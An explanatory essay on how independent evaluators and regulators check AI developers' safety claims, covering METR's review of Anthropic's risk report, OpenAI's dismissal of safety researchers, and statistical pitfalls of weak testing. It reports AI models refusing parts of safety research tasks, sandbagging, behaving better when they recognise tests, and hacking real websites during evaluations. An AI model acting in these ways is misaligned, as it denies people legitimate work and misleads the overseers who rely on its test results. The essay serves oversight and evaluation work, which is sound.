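Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes a similar warning from California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. She said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and she named no evaluator, but it agrees with what Saurous said publicly about his own field.

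### What evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator's contract can affect a published review as much as its funding does. METR described its terms in unusual detail in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate.

Anthropic and METR had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement. From 6 March 2026, Anthropic gave a small team at METR confidential material, including an internal review of the risk report, some results of its monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from its staff survey. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two versions of its review on 27 April. One version assessed the risk report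 as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review before publication, and METR could tell readers if it had done so. Anthropic made no redactions. It also had a general veto over publication, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. METR said it aims to allow only redactions in future.

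Anthropic let METR publish unwelcome criticism, which is evidence that it was not using its veto to hide ordinary disagreement. This is weaker evidence that Anthropic would have allowed a more damaging review. The veto could also have affected METR's wording even if Anthropic never used it, because a reviewer who fears losing the whole report may soften a paragraph. METR does not report any such pressure.

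One useful protection in the agreement was that METR could say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had blocked the review, readers would have known that it existed and could have asked what had happened to it. Without that permission, a veto could have gone unnoticed, and readers would have seen only the reviews that developers allowed.

In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for stronger terms. They urged developers to use evaluators with full editorial control, give several groups the same access as the company's own safety staff, and make sure evaluators disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. If one group became too friendly with the developer, another might still publish what it left out. Full editorial control is harder to allow in tests for weapons capabilities, because a detailed report could help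 someone build a weapon. If the developer could remove only those details and had to note each removal, readers could still see how much was missing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will explain internal records and point out what is missing. In early October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its employees can do this.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was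 his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

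OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. In its full statement, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models and repeated its commitment to embedded assessors.

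*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. The two sides therefore agree that contact with outsiders was at least part of the dispute, but disagree about whether anyone broke the rules. OpenAI has not published what it says the researchers mishandled, possibly for legal or privacy reasons. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was responding fairly to a breach or punishing the researchers for candour.

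The effect on evaluators may be similar either way. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to three colleagues losing their jobs has a reason to avoid all such conversations. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. A written list of what staff may share with an embedded evaluator would reduce that fear and make it easier to judge later whether someone had broken the rules.

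### California's licensed auditors

California has gone further than the White House accord, though most of its system does not exist yet. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

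Newsom then issued an executive order to speed up the work. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027. He also asked experts whether the law should require independent auditors inside the largest developers.

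The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarizes its main proposals. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed auditors would turn them into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators would then see criticisms that a developer had kept out of a public report.

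The experts also recommended letting the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or lacked the necessary skill. They advised California to consider having officials assign auditors to developers, which would prevent developers from shopping for an auditor, as the Gujarat reform did for plants. Developers may still pay their auditors under this plan, because the experts also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing project. A regulator could still break the link between an auditor's pay and its findings by fixing the fees in advance.

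The recommendations are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them until December. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that developers tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which he thought could make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan was more worried about developers testing for show, and thought strong legal requirements could prevent it. Both could be right if the law specifies thorough tests instead of only requiring a certificate. CNBC reported that lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using independent verification organisations.

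### What AI could borrow from Gujarat

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. Developers could each pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and paying evaluators from it would not require any secret information about a model. Anthropic already supports pooled funding in principle. But the soft pressure Saurous described comes from evaluators' need for access, so developers would also have to lose the power to choose which evaluators get it.

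Random assignment can stop a developer from rewarding a favorable report with more work, even when there are few evaluators. If only three are qualified, a developer will soon meet the same one again, but the evaluator's next job will depend on the draw, not on whether the developer liked its last report. The draw would have to be limited to evaluators with the right skills, because a group that knows biology may be poor at testing whether a model can hack. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year when it takes time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would also limit how many outsiders see a developer's secrets.

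Evaluators' limited capacity is a bigger problem. METR spent just over seven weeks reviewing one part of one risk report. If five developers each produced four such reports a year, and each review occupied a team for that long, the 20 reviews would keep three teams busy almost all year, leaving them almost no time to review the other parts of the reports or repeat each other's work. Until the field grows, a rule that every model needs an assigned evaluator would therefore either delay releases or encourage hasty reviews.

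Gujarat's flat fee was high enough to pay for proper measurements, so an auditor could report honestly without losing money. An AI evaluator similarly needs enough days with the model, enough computing power and the same tools that a determined attacker could use. If the developer is allowed to offer only two days with a restricted version, the evaluator may accurately report the results of a test that was too weak to find anything. A regulator could set minimum levels of time and access, just as the researchers set the fee.

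Back-checks are the hardest feature to transfer because an AI model has no single true score for a second evaluator to measure. A college engineer could measure the same chimney as the auditor, with the same type of instrument, and compare the result with a legal limit. GPT-6 Astra, however, had two different scores on the same games, and both were accurate.

A second team could rerun the test on the same model version with the original set-up and rescore the transcripts. This would catch altered scores, missing runs and mistakes in the scoring code, but not weak elicitation, because the team would repeat the same weak test.

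To catch that, the second team would need freedom to try harder. Suppose the first evaluator reports that a model completed 20 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and a second evaluator gets 45 percent with better tools. If the transcripts show that the model didn't cheat, the first result understated what the model can do. A second result of 20 percent would be less informative, because both teams might have missed the same method. Such a back-check can therefore expose a false pass, but it can't confirm a true one as firmly as a second chimney reading could.

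This also affects how to pay for accuracy. Gujarat's formula assumed that the back-check was right on average. In danger testing, a fund could instead pay a bonus to any team that demonstrated a capability the first evaluator missed, and reduce the first evaluator's pay when the gap between their results was large. The fund would have to check the transcripts carefully, or it would reward teams for counting a model's cheating as ability.

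Testers could also create cases where they know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor sometimes secretly changes what is being monitored and checks whether the monitor reports the change. An AI regulator could similarly test evaluators on models trained to hide a known ability, like those in the sandbagging experiments. If an evaluator declared such a model harmless, the regulator would know it had missed the ability. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so this test would measure an evaluator's skill only roughly.

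Evaluators might also guess which models were planted, especially if they were expecting a particular company's new release. The method would therefore suit a licensing exam better than a surprise inspection. Given the cheating at KPMG and EY, the regulator would be wise to run the exam itself.

The back-checkers would need to be independent of both the auditor and the developer. In Gujarat they were colleges that could not compete for the plants' business. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could play that role for AI, since it does not need fees from developers. It would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unless a law gave it that right.

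Even truthful evaluators would change little if a bad report had no consequences. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator was already willing to cut off their power, while plants only slightly over the limit mostly did not.

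## Judging a developer's claim that a model is below a danger threshold

Most people cannot inspect an AI developer's logs or send in an auditor. They have a system card or a risk report, in which the developer claims that its new model is not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Careful reading will seldom prove such a claim false, but it can show how well the published evidence supports it. It helps to go through the report in this order:

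1. Write down the exact claim, and note whether it concerns what the model can do or the safeguards around it.
2. Find the result that would have contradicted the claim, and check whether the developer named it before testing.
3. Check which version of the model produced each result.
4. Note the tools, time and attempts that the model had.
5. Compare the score with the scores of people and of earlier models.
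6. Look for tests that the developer ran but did not report, or reported last time and has since dropped.
7. Follow the reasoning from the scores to the conclusion.

A developer that calls a model "low risk" may mean that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards keep people from using them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 helping small groups make known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It based this on ASL-3 safeguards, including filters meant to block dangerous answers, rather than on the model knowing too little to help. A reader therefore needed to know whether the filters were running, which no test of the model's abilities would have shown. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later disclosed that the filters had not covered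 its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there.

The February report also shows why readers need to check which model version each result comes from. One column of results for Opus 4.6 includes a trial that Anthropic had run only on an older model, Claude Opus 4, as a note in the table explains. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, and those with access to a version of Claude without safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high.

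Anthropic's threshold in that trial was 2.8 times, or a score of 70 percent. The 63 percent score had a margin of 13 points either way, so the true score could have been above the threshold. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 anyway. A developer that reported only "below the threshold" would have been accurate but would have left out how close the score was.

Comparisons can change how a reader interprets a score. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent on a test of creative biology, compared with 52 percent for the previous model, Opus 4.5, and 14 percent for people with doctorates in biology. Without those comparisons, 60 percent might look mediocre. Comparisons with earlier models can also help expose sandbagging. If a new model does better than the last one on ordinary biology but worse on dangerous biology, the developer should explain why.

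Missing results are harder to notice. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for their ability to help with biological and cyber attacks, but it did not publish the results. Developers can also leave out earlier warnings. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology benchmark was no longer hard enough to rule out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that benchmark, without repeating the warning.

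### How an accurate score becomes a false pass

Weak elicitation can produce a false pass even if only one tool is missing. Suppose an attack has four stages, and with proper tools the model has a 90 percent chance of completing each one. It will finish the whole attack about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If the testers leave out software that one stage needs, and the chance of completing that stage drops to 5 percent, the model will finish the attack less than 4 percent of the time (0.9³ × 0.05). The testers can truthfully report that figure, but a real attacker would install the software.

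The more often a dangerous model would also pass a test, the less a pass should reassure the reader. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and a harmless model would pass the test 95 percent of the time. If the test is thorough and a dangerous model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass should lower the estimate to about 2.6 percent. If the test is weak and a dangerous model would pass 60 percent of the time, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 14 percent.

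A model can score much lower under weak elicitation than under strong elicitation. On one set of hacking tests, Meta's model scored 5 percent when Meta ran them and 100 percent when other researchers ran them with better elicitation. The model still had no dangerous hacking ability, as Meta had concluded, but the 5 percent score was not evidence for that.

Google DeepMind first reported that its model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research when given one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. The second figure better reflects how people would use the model, since a researcher can often generate several solutions and keep the best.

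On part of a set of AI research tasks, METR scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Anthropic scored the same model at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. But if most of the difference came from elicitation, changing the tester affected the score about ten times as much as changing the model did.

The Opus 4.6 system card contains a similar case within one company. In one test, the model had to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made the code 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work). This was more than double its result with Anthropic's standard set-up. The standard result was therefore below about 214, so the model passed the 300-fold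 line only with the experimental scaffold.

Readers can look for signs that the testers stopped too soon. If a model solves 20 percent of the tasks with one attempt at each, 30 percent with ten and 31 percent with a hundred, more attempts would probably add little. If it solves 20, 35 and then 50 percent, the score is still climbing, and nobody knows where it would level off. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart if the developer publishes only one of the scores.

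### OpenAI's case for o3

When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it judged the model to be below its High threshold for biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of this, and it reported four tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

The comparison with humans made the claim harder to believe. o3 did so well on one test that OpenAI thought the test was close to losing its value. On the other three, it matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI did not explain why a model with these scores was still below the threshold, or what score would have changed its mind, so the second and last steps of the reading procedure yield no answer.

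OpenAI could have argued, perhaps correctly, that a novice who gets expert answers may still ruin the experiment, because laboratory work requires practical skill that written questions don't test. It could have supported that argument with a trial in which novices attempted harmless laboratory work with the model's help. Without something of the kind, the four results fit a dangerous model at least as well as a safe one, though that isn't evidence that o3 was dangerous.

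Other developers left similar gaps that year. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely get people past the main obstacles to making a weapon. The only supporting scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human results for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern and repeatedly pointed out that it was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and a less capable model can still be dangerous.

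A developer may have a security reason for saying little, since an attacker could use a list of the skills its model lacks to work out what to find elsewhere. That would justify giving the full argument only to an outside evaluator, but not asking the public to treat strong test results as reassuring.

### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave a fuller explanation in its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, when its policy still included a threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It acknowledged that the model had saturated most of its automated tests for this ability, scoring too high for the tests to show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic described the model as being in a "gray zone" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold.

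Some scores were above Anthropic's thresholds. On one internal set of research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.613, while the designer of the tests had judged 0.6 to be the level of an entry-level researcher. On the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45, just short of half. Anthropic takes a score below such a threshold to suggest that the model can't do the job, but a score above it leaves the question open. Most of the tests left it open, so the company needed other evidence.

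Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was below a danger threshold relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The system card and METR's later review together report the answers from before and after Anthropic contacted some respondents.

| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
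|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50 percent) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months, with improvements | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer to the question | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers pointed towards danger. It had some reason to, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model's abilities. But re-checking only the answers that pointed towards danger can reduce the number of warnings even if the group's overall opinion hasn't changed.

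In the risk report, Anthropic wrote only that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic had told METR privately that one of the five never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but then Anthropic had 15 answers to its question and reported 16.

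METR called this a significant issue, meaning a problem that creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. It gave the same label to the answer options, which probably matter more. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent and someone who put it at one in a thousand would both have chosen it. If all 15 had thought the chance was 30 percent, the table would look the same, and few people would call a 30 percent chance very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people write any percentage.

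METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged staff towards a reassuring answer. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is the tier above the one Anthropic was using. The opening line told staff that their answers were a main input to the decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor and did not think it was inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose.

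METR also listed the small number of respondents as a minor problem. If 10 percent of the company's researchers believed that the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19 percent of the time (0.9¹⁶). Some respondents had also based their opinion partly on earlier versions of the model. METR doubted that people could judge these questions accurately at all, because its randomised trials of AI tools had left it sceptical of what software developers say about the tools' effect on their work.

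thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quoted a reaction from the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". Employees who expect a release next week may be reluctant to be the one person holding it up. There is no direct evidence that this affected anyone's answer.

### Where METR agreed with Anthropic

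Anthropic published the five worrying answers in the system card, along with the fact that it had gone back to those five people, so anyone who compared the system card with the risk report could see that the sentence in the risk report was incomplete. METR learned of the missing answer from Anthropic. METR saw no reason to think that the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on staff, though it had only summaries of them.

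METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. Customers had also been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed.

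This outside evidence was a good reason to believe the claim in May, but people deciding on a release in February did not yet have the months of public experience that followed. Readers of a new system card don't have such experience either. For a much more capable model, waiting to see whether anything goes wrong could also be dangerous.

METR was less sure about the step from the survey to the conclusion. Even if Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher, AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. If a model wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the data while people only chose what to study, research could advance very quickly, with many of the same dangers, even though the model had not replaced the researchers. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought the proxy was probably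 sound but wanted an explicit argument for it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the participants, but there is no public sign that it did. A copy of the report on Anthropic's website has the original wording, and Anthropic's log of policy updates up to late May lists no change, although a correction to a risk report might not appear there.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's August report included a test of how well models could substitute for the company's own researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. These scores are more informative than a yes-or-no survey result such as "none of the participants" because readers can compare them across models. On a general index of capability, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, so readers still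 need to know which measure the company's conclusion depends on.

The August report also covered Model 2, which Anthropic plans to use only within the company. Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases a model, so Model 2 might never have appeared in one. Someone who read only the system cards could have believed every claim in them and still not known what Anthropic's most capable system could do.

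### When the model recognises the test

Some safety claims depend on how a model behaves when it has the chance to do harm. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 relied partly on an alignment assessment, a set of tests and observations meant to reveal whether a model has harmful goals of its own. The assessment found no sign of dangerous, consistent goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) questioned how sensitive Anthropic's assessment was, because many of the tests used artificial situations. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. METR calls this evaluation awareness.

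Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of 100 tests, it has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of behaving well in all of them, so the testers will almost certainly catch it. If it recognises 80, only the other 20 can reveal the misbehaviour, and its chance of behaving well throughout rises to about 36 percent (0.95²⁰). If it does behave well throughout, the developer would report a perfect record over 100 tests in either case.

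Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 associated with recognising a test, and the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse. Results on other tests changed little. The model may have been behaving better because it recognised that it was being tested. Or recognising a fake situation may be part of how it recognises a malicious request, in which case suppressing that ability would also make it easier to fool in real use.

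Anthropic also checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its danger tests and used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted help. A researcher then reviewed the suspicious cases. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging but acknowledged that the check could easily have missed subtle sandbagging that didn't appear in the model's reasoning.

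Outside testers had little time to evaluate the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so many signs that the model knew it was being tested that it could not formally assess the model in the time it had. These results are not evidence that the model is unsafe, but they add little support to a claim that it is safe.

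METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. thezvi reproduces the company's explanation that its arguments still pointed to a very low risk but its uncertainty had grown.

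### Lapses that developers have admitted

Developers sometimes reveal problems in their testing that no reader could have found. In its 2024 policy review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its danger tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, including best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. These are among the easiest ways to improve a model's score. Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

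The admission is two years old and concerns much weaker models, but it shows that a developer with a published commitment to thorough testing can leave out an ordinary step. The scores would have looked normal, but Anthropic had recorded the omission in its internal report on the tests, so an evaluator with access to that report could have learned of it earlier.

The August 2026 report included more serious lapses. One, according to thezvi, was that models under evaluation had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions. In three incidents, the models hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past evaluations.

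Unintended internet access could raise a model's score by letting it look up answers, so this mistake would not produce a false pass. But if the company could overlook a mistake that led to attacks on real websites, it could also overlook a missing tool or a time limit that was too short. Those mistakes lower a score without causing attacks, so they would be less likely to be noticed.

In another case, Claude agents refused to do parts of a safety research task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later, according to the financial site Webull. The same oversight in a danger test would produce a false pass, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that tries and fails. Attackers may find a way around the refusal, so testers need to count refusals separately.

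Webull also reported that Anthropic had accidentally let a model's private reasoning affect its reward in at least 2.7 percent of training episodes for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A model that gets a higher reward when its reasoning looks good to the grader may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the transcripts less useful to a tester searching them for signs of sandbagging. Anthropic aims to reduce the share of affected episodes to below 0.1 percent.

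thezvi, who criticises much of the report's argument, was moderately reassured by these disclosures because the company did not have to make them and he had expected mistakes at least as bad. Readers should be careful not to rank developers by the number of lapses they admit, since a company that reports none may have looked less hard or said less.

### What needs inside access

METR's two reviews of Opus 4.6 make it unusually clear what a reader can learn without private material, because METR notes which of its points came from such material.

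| Problem | Could an outside reader have found it? |
|---|---|
| Five staff members first gave worrying answers | Yes, in the system card |
| The survey asked only whether the chance was above 50 percent | Yes, in the risk report |
| The argument overlooked research that speeds up without full automation | Yes, by following the reasoning |
| One person never answered the question | No |
| The survey's title and table heading were leading | No |
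| The question allowed only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, a word missing from the report | No |
| A test of the model's ability to sabotage work secretly had methodological flaws | No, Anthropic told METR privately |
| Staff may have felt pressure in the follow-up conversations | No, and METR saw only summaries |

Most of the problems that readers can see without special access are gaps in the developer's argument. For example, the developer may not say what result would change its mind, may give no human baseline, or may restate "less than 50 percent" as "very low". Readers can fairly conclude from such a gap that the developer has not shown the model to be below the threshold, though the model may well be below it.

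Readers can only partly detect weak elicitation from a report. A careful report will list the tools and the number of attempts, and a reader can object if they seem inadequate. But testing whether a better set-up would have raised the score requires access to the model. Before release, only the developer and the evaluators it approves have that access. After release, anyone can run the test, though the public version may refuse dangerous tasks.

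Inside access can also reduce suspicion of a developer. METR was at first worried that Anthropic's training might reward models for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for this, and it privately shared more of the results, including that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. It had also asked people to review the unscanned tasks, which seemed no more worrying than the rest. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor.

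## Rules that make a false pass harder and less profitable

A regulator, a school board or a company's own directors can set rules before a test starts, while someone reading the finished report has to accept whatever test the developer chose to run. Good rules make a false pass harder to produce or less profitable. Some rules that work well for exams do little for tests for danger, and a few can make those tests worse.

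### Markers with no stake in the result

New York's exam scores stopped bunching at the pass mark once people outside the school did the marking. A marker who gains nothing from a pass has no reason to change a 64 to a passing 65. Central marking costs money and delays results, but it works well for exams because the pupil has already done her best by the time the marker sees the paper.

In a test for dangerous capabilities, someone also has to draw out the model's full ability. A contractor who gains nothing from a pass may not gain anything from finding a danger either. If he gives up after an hour, the model gets a low score and passes. Neutral scoring can't correct this, because the scorer sees only what the model did with the tools it had.

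Blind scoring helps when the score depends on judgment. A developer could mix transcripts from its new model with transcripts from older models, remove the model names, and give them to scorers who don't know the threshold. The scorers might recognise the new model by its style or ability, but it would be harder for them to favour it.

### Fixing the attempts and the analysis in advance

Before testing, a developer can write down the model version, tools, prompts and number of attempts it will use, how it will count timeouts and refusals, and what score would be a fail. Stopping early at a lucky score or dropping questions afterwards would then depart from the plan. A plan for Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 could have required follow-up questions for all 16 people or for none.

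The plan for a test of dangerous capabilities should set a minimum number of attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. A plan that allowed one attempt with no software tools would only commit the developer to a weak test.

Testers also sometimes have honest reasons to change a plan, such as finding broken tasks or a model that cheats in a way nobody expected. A ban on changes would force them to publish results they know to be bad. A better rule lets them depart from the plan if they also report the result the original plan gives.

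A tester may also benefit from committing in advance to how it will test. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer with a worker on probation. At every moment the employer can hire the worker, fire him or keep testing, and a bad worker can pay to fake good evidence. The employer can't just test as hard as possible, because a test that could quickly win the worker a job also gives him more reason to fake it. An employer who can't commit to a future policy either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake. An employer who can commit keeps the test the same throughout probation, even when nearly certain whether the worker is good. By analogy, a regulator might do better to promise that it will keep testing a trusted developer as thoroughly as any other, though the model is too simple to settle that.

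### Publishing every result

Requiring developers to publish every result prevents them from reporting only the best one, but it can also penalize those who test the most. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A developer that runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model has about a 64 percent chance of at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰), while one that runs two has about a 10 percent chance. If the public treats every alarm as a scandal, developers will learn to run fewer tests.

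Requiring a minimum set of tests would reduce that problem, as would deciding beforehand how to combine the results. Some results also contain dangerous details, so a developer may have to give the full results to a regulator and publish only a summary. The rule also fails if a developer leaves some runs off the list.

### Secret questions and secret cutoffs

When England's teachers no longer knew the pass mark for the phonics check in advance, the spike in scores at 32, the usual pass mark, disappeared. Secrecy works there because the government sets the cutoff and teachers mark the test. An AI developer that sets its own threshold already knows it. If a regulator set a secret threshold instead, developers wouldn't know when to prepare stronger safeguards, and the public couldn't check whether the threshold had moved. A developer could also still pass without knowing the threshold, by withholding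 a tool from the model during testing to push its score far below any likely cutoff.

Secret questions are more useful, because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen. But they don't always make scores a better guide for customers. Dave and colleagues simulated a switch from public benchmarks to private ones, where companies couldn't see the questions or how much each skill counted. The gap between scores and customers' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks and grew on a few, depending on which skills got more credit after the switch.

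In the theoretical model from *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), choosing the test at random never helps the tester. Whether the tester should run tests together or one after another in this model depends on whether the person being tested responds by faking or by really improving.

### Random retests

American car makers do most emissions testing in their own facilities, much as AI developers test their own models. The Environmental Protection Agency then audits the data and repeats the tests on some of the vehicles.

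How many products need retesting depends on the penalty and on what share of fakes a retest exposes. Suppose faking costs nothing and a retest exposes only half of all fakes. If the penalty is no larger than the gain from a false pass, even retesting every product won't make honesty more profitable than faking.

Retesting all of AI developers' most capable models is affordable, because each developer releases only a few a year. The bigger problem is that a retest can repeat the original mistake. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory tests and cut the car's emissions only while they ran, so another laboratory test would have given the same false pass. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. An AI retest likewise needs a different set-up, chosen by someone other than the original tester.

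### Small steps instead of one cliff

A single cutoff makes the point that turns a fail into a pass extremely valuable. Suppose a pass at 65 is worth 10 to a marker, and each point she adds involves effort and risk equal to a loss of 2. Raising a 64 to 65 gains her 8, and raising a 61 to 65 still gains her 2. Now suppose that the reward instead rises by 1 for each point between 60 and 70. Each added point is then a net loss of 1, so she doesn't change any marks.

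Making the consequences change gradually with the score can spread misreporting instead of stopping it. If the person reporting the scores loses only 0.5 for each point she adds, she gains by adding points anywhere between 60 and 70. The false marks would be spread across that range, and a test for bunching at the threshold would probably miss them.

For AI models, several tiers of safeguards could replace a single choice between release and no release. This would reduce the value of a false pass just below each threshold. Tiers help less if a developer can drop several at once by leaving one tool out of the evaluation. Some decisions also can't be split into steps. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can't take them back.

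### Why the best test can be deliberately inaccurate

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) asked what test a regulator should use if it knows that people will fake the inputs. In one of their examples, emissions testing, the regulator wants to approve only cars that meet its standard, while the manufacturer wants approval for every car. The regulator announces the test, and the manufacturer then secretly decides how much to fake. Faking costs more the further the false reading is from the true one.

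Suppose cars get a cleanliness score from 0 to 100, and the regulator wants to approve those that deserve 60 or more. Approval is worth 10 to the manufacturer, and each faked point costs 1. A cutoff of 60 would be perfectly accurate if nobody faked, but the manufacturer of a car that deserves 51 will pay 9 to reach 60, so every car that deserves more than 50 passes.

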